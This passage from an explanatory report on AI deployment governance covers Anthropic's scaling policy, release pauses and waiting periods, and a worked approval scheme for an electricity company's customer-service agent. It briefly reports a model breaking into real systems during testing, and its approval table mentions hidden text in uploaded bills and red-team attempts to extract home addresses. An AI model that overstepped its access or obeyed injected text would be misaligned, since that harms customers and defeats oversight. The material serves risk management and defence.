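Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic aims to meet the recommendations but does not commit to following them alone. It reasons that if one careful developer stops while the rest carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development.

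The new policy does commit Anthropic to delay as needed if it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But companies keep their research secret, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether such a condition applies. The change may be sensible strategy, but it makes the company's next decision harder to predict from its policy.

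Anthropic now explains its decisions in risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months instead of with each release. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must also approve the report. This extra approval is a good safeguard against a series of releases that each look marginal.

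### Two ways to hold a model back

In April 2026, Anthropic decided to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. This was a conditional yes, and the condition was who could use the model. A rule based only on the model's capabilities could not have produced this decision, because the same skill at building exploits helps both defenders and attackers.

That decision had two limits. The restriction was most useful until somebody else released a comparable model, and defenders had less than five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Choosing customers carefully also does not make a developer's own tests safe. Mythos 5 broke into real systems during testing in July.

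In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Dario Amodei's explanation that the classifiers that detect misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

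The more capable model needs stronger safeguards that are not ready, so its release has to wait, which is how a capability threshold should work. To judge the eventual release, an outsider would need to know what the standard is and how far short of it the classifiers fell.

### Should every new model wait?

Anthropic announced two further delays on the same day. It postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, as Gangwar reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026). That wait applies to internal use. Ziosi and colleagues note that far less is known about how developers approve models for internal use than about public releases, even though companies usually use their most advanced models internally first.

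A fixed waiting period helps because developers know least about a model in its first days, when they are also most eager to use it. If every model has to wait, nobody needs to argue that a particular one is dangerous, and a cautious employee does not have to hold up a launch alone.

The obvious objection is the delay. A company that finished four frontier models a year would wait 56 days in total before using them for research, though it could keep working with older models. Delay can also harm people outside the company, because defenders find fewer flaws while a model like Mythos Preview is held back. Competitors may not wait. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each gains by defecting.

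There is little evidence on what a pause costs a developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced his company to pause its own training, so Anthropic is not the only developer to have paused. Anthropic's shares rose on news of its pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's share price is weak evidence of the cost over a year, but it counts against the idea that investors always punish caution.

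In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to set the pace of AI development. He considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable, and proposes "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers rules that block training and deployment until safeguards are ready, rather than limits on computing power, because such rules reward developers for building safer technology. A federal centre could decide when a pause is necessary.

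Another, simpler weakness of a fixed wait is that it ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about 78 person-days. In 14 days, ten of them working days, the same six people working full-time could contribute only 60 person-days, too few to finish one round. A wait that depends only on a result can last for months, or end as soon as the company persuades itself that the result is good enough. Amodei's training delay combines both kinds of wait, lasting until at least January, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

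The electricity company can do something similar cheaply when the developer offers a new model version. For 14 days, the old version can keep serving customers while the new one drafts answers to the same enquiries (about 28,000) but cannot send them or issue refunds. The company switches only if the 14 days are over and the new version has passed its tests. An urgent security fix may justify a shorter wait, but somebody should then record the reason and any tests the company skipped.

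### Who should decide, and what happens to objections?

The person who wants the system should not be the only one to judge whether it is safe. Measure 8.1 of the EU Code divides responsibility for managing risk among four roles. Executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, who is not responsible for that work, supports and monitors them. A board committee oversees the process, and auditors check it.

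A smaller organisation can apply the same principle with fewer people. In the electricity company, the head of customer service wants the agent and will answer for its mistakes, so she owns the risk and proposes the approval. The chief risk officer, whose bonus does not depend on call-centre savings, can refuse it. If they disagree, the chief executive decides and signs. The duty supervisor can switch the agent off at any hour without asking any of them, because stopping it for a night does far less harm than leaving it running until they can meet.

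Disagreement is useful only if it reaches the people who decide. Anthropic sends a risk report and the internal criticism of it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and then to the board. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously and choose between recipients, including at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer go to at least one board member. Under the Code, open challenge and protection for people who raise concerns are likewise signs of a healthy risk culture.

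Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers form their own views before they read the developer's analysis or hear from their colleagues, because groups tend to settle on the first view they hear. The electricity company can ask each participant to write down a verdict and the main reason for it before the meeting.

Those who still disagree afterwards should put their objection in the approval record in their own words and name a fact that would show they were right. Suppose a call-centre supervisor thinks two people cannot review all the larger refunds carefully. She writes that the backlog will exceed two days within a month. The company can then measure the backlog and reopen the approval if she is right.

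### Making a yes conditional

A conditional yes is often better than a refusal, because some evidence can be collected only in real use. But the conditions have to limit the damage while the company collects it.

Narrower permissions are usually the most reliable condition. If the agent cannot change bank details, the company does not have to estimate how often a fraudster might persuade it to. The payment software or the database should enforce the limit.

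Staged access limits how many people an undiscovered fault can affect. Samwald and colleagues give vetted users and gradual expansion as examples. The electricity company could start by giving the agent 100 of its 2,000 daily enquiries, or 3,000 over 30 days. If staff read all 3,000 conversations and find no case of a particular fault, its true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, which could still mean two cases a day at full volume. If they read only 300 and find none, the limit is 1 in 100. The company should therefore decide which faults it could tolerate at full volume, then work out how long the first stage must last and how many conversations staff must read.

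Monitoring needs somebody who will act on the results. For each measurement, the approval should name who checks it, how often, and the value at which they stop the agent. For the 200 daily test questions, the company might investigate at 10 wrong answers and stop the agent at 16.

An approval should also expire, and the agent should then stop unless somebody renews the approval. Otherwise, a busy manager can extend it by doing nothing. Six months is a reasonable period for the electricity company. Under the Code, developers should likewise update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a more capable model is about to replace them.

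Rollback means returning to an earlier version or to manual work. It is realistic only if the developer still offers the old version, or if employees still know how to do the job. It also does not undo the effects of letters the newer version has already sent.

Finally, the approval should list the events that reopen it before the expiry date. The Code's list for developers is easy to adapt:

- The model changes, or the company gives it a new tool, more data or more computing time.
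- Somebody wants to use the agent or its output for a new purpose.
- The agent, or a similar one elsewhere, causes a serious incident or nearly does.
- A new way of testing or attacking such systems makes the old evidence doubtful.

The Code requires a developer who deliberately changes a model to complete the new assessment before the change reaches the market. The electricity company should apply the same rule to its own changes. It can't control incidents elsewhere, so it needs somebody to read the news and the developer's notices. If the list of triggers is so long that staff have to reopen the approval every week, they will soon do so without thinking.

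### The electricity company's decision

The company should decide about each permission separately. If it votes on the whole agent at once, good evidence about refunds may lead it to approve the bank details permission on weak evidence.

| The agent would | Evidence | Gap | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the published tariffs | The documents are public, and the agent cannot edit them | None found | None | Yes |
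| Answer questions about bills | 200 test questions a day; replays of last year's messages | New kinds of question; errors in tariff documents | Fixed model version; 100 enquiries a day at first; notice of tariff changes | Conditional yes |
| Read the customer's account | The new key opens only that account | Whether the developer deletes messages as promised | Names and account numbers removed before messages leave the company | Conditional yes |
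| Refund up to 50 euros | Tests at 49, 50 and 51 euros; repeated requests blocked | The total restarts when the company reissues a bill | Engineers carry the total over to the new bill and test it before launch | Conditional yes |
| Check bills that customers upload | A copy without tools reads them and can give only three answers | Hidden text could produce a false "genuine" | An employee confirms every "genuine" | Conditional yes |
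| Mark bills as disputed | A day's trial with the agent switched off | Wrong marks may stay hidden for weeks | Warnings stop during an outage; staff check a weekly sample | Conditional yes |
| See customers' home addresses | 60 failed attempts by the red team | Up to 5% of attempts might still succeed, and one could lead to violence | None that is worth the risk | No |
| Change bank details | No tests with this tool | How often a fraudster would succeed | New application after sealed tests, with a phone call to confirm each change | No, for now |
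| Pick homes for inspection | About 92% of the inspections would disturb honest customers | None that would change the answer | None | No |

The approval runs from January to the end of June and covers one model version in one company. It names the head of customer service as the risk owner and includes the supervisor's prediction about the backlog. The refund permission stays switched off until an engineer has reissued a test bill twice without getting a second 50-euro refund. If nobody renews the approval by 30 June, the agent stops answering at midnight and eight employees take over the next morning, starting with the customers who face disconnection.
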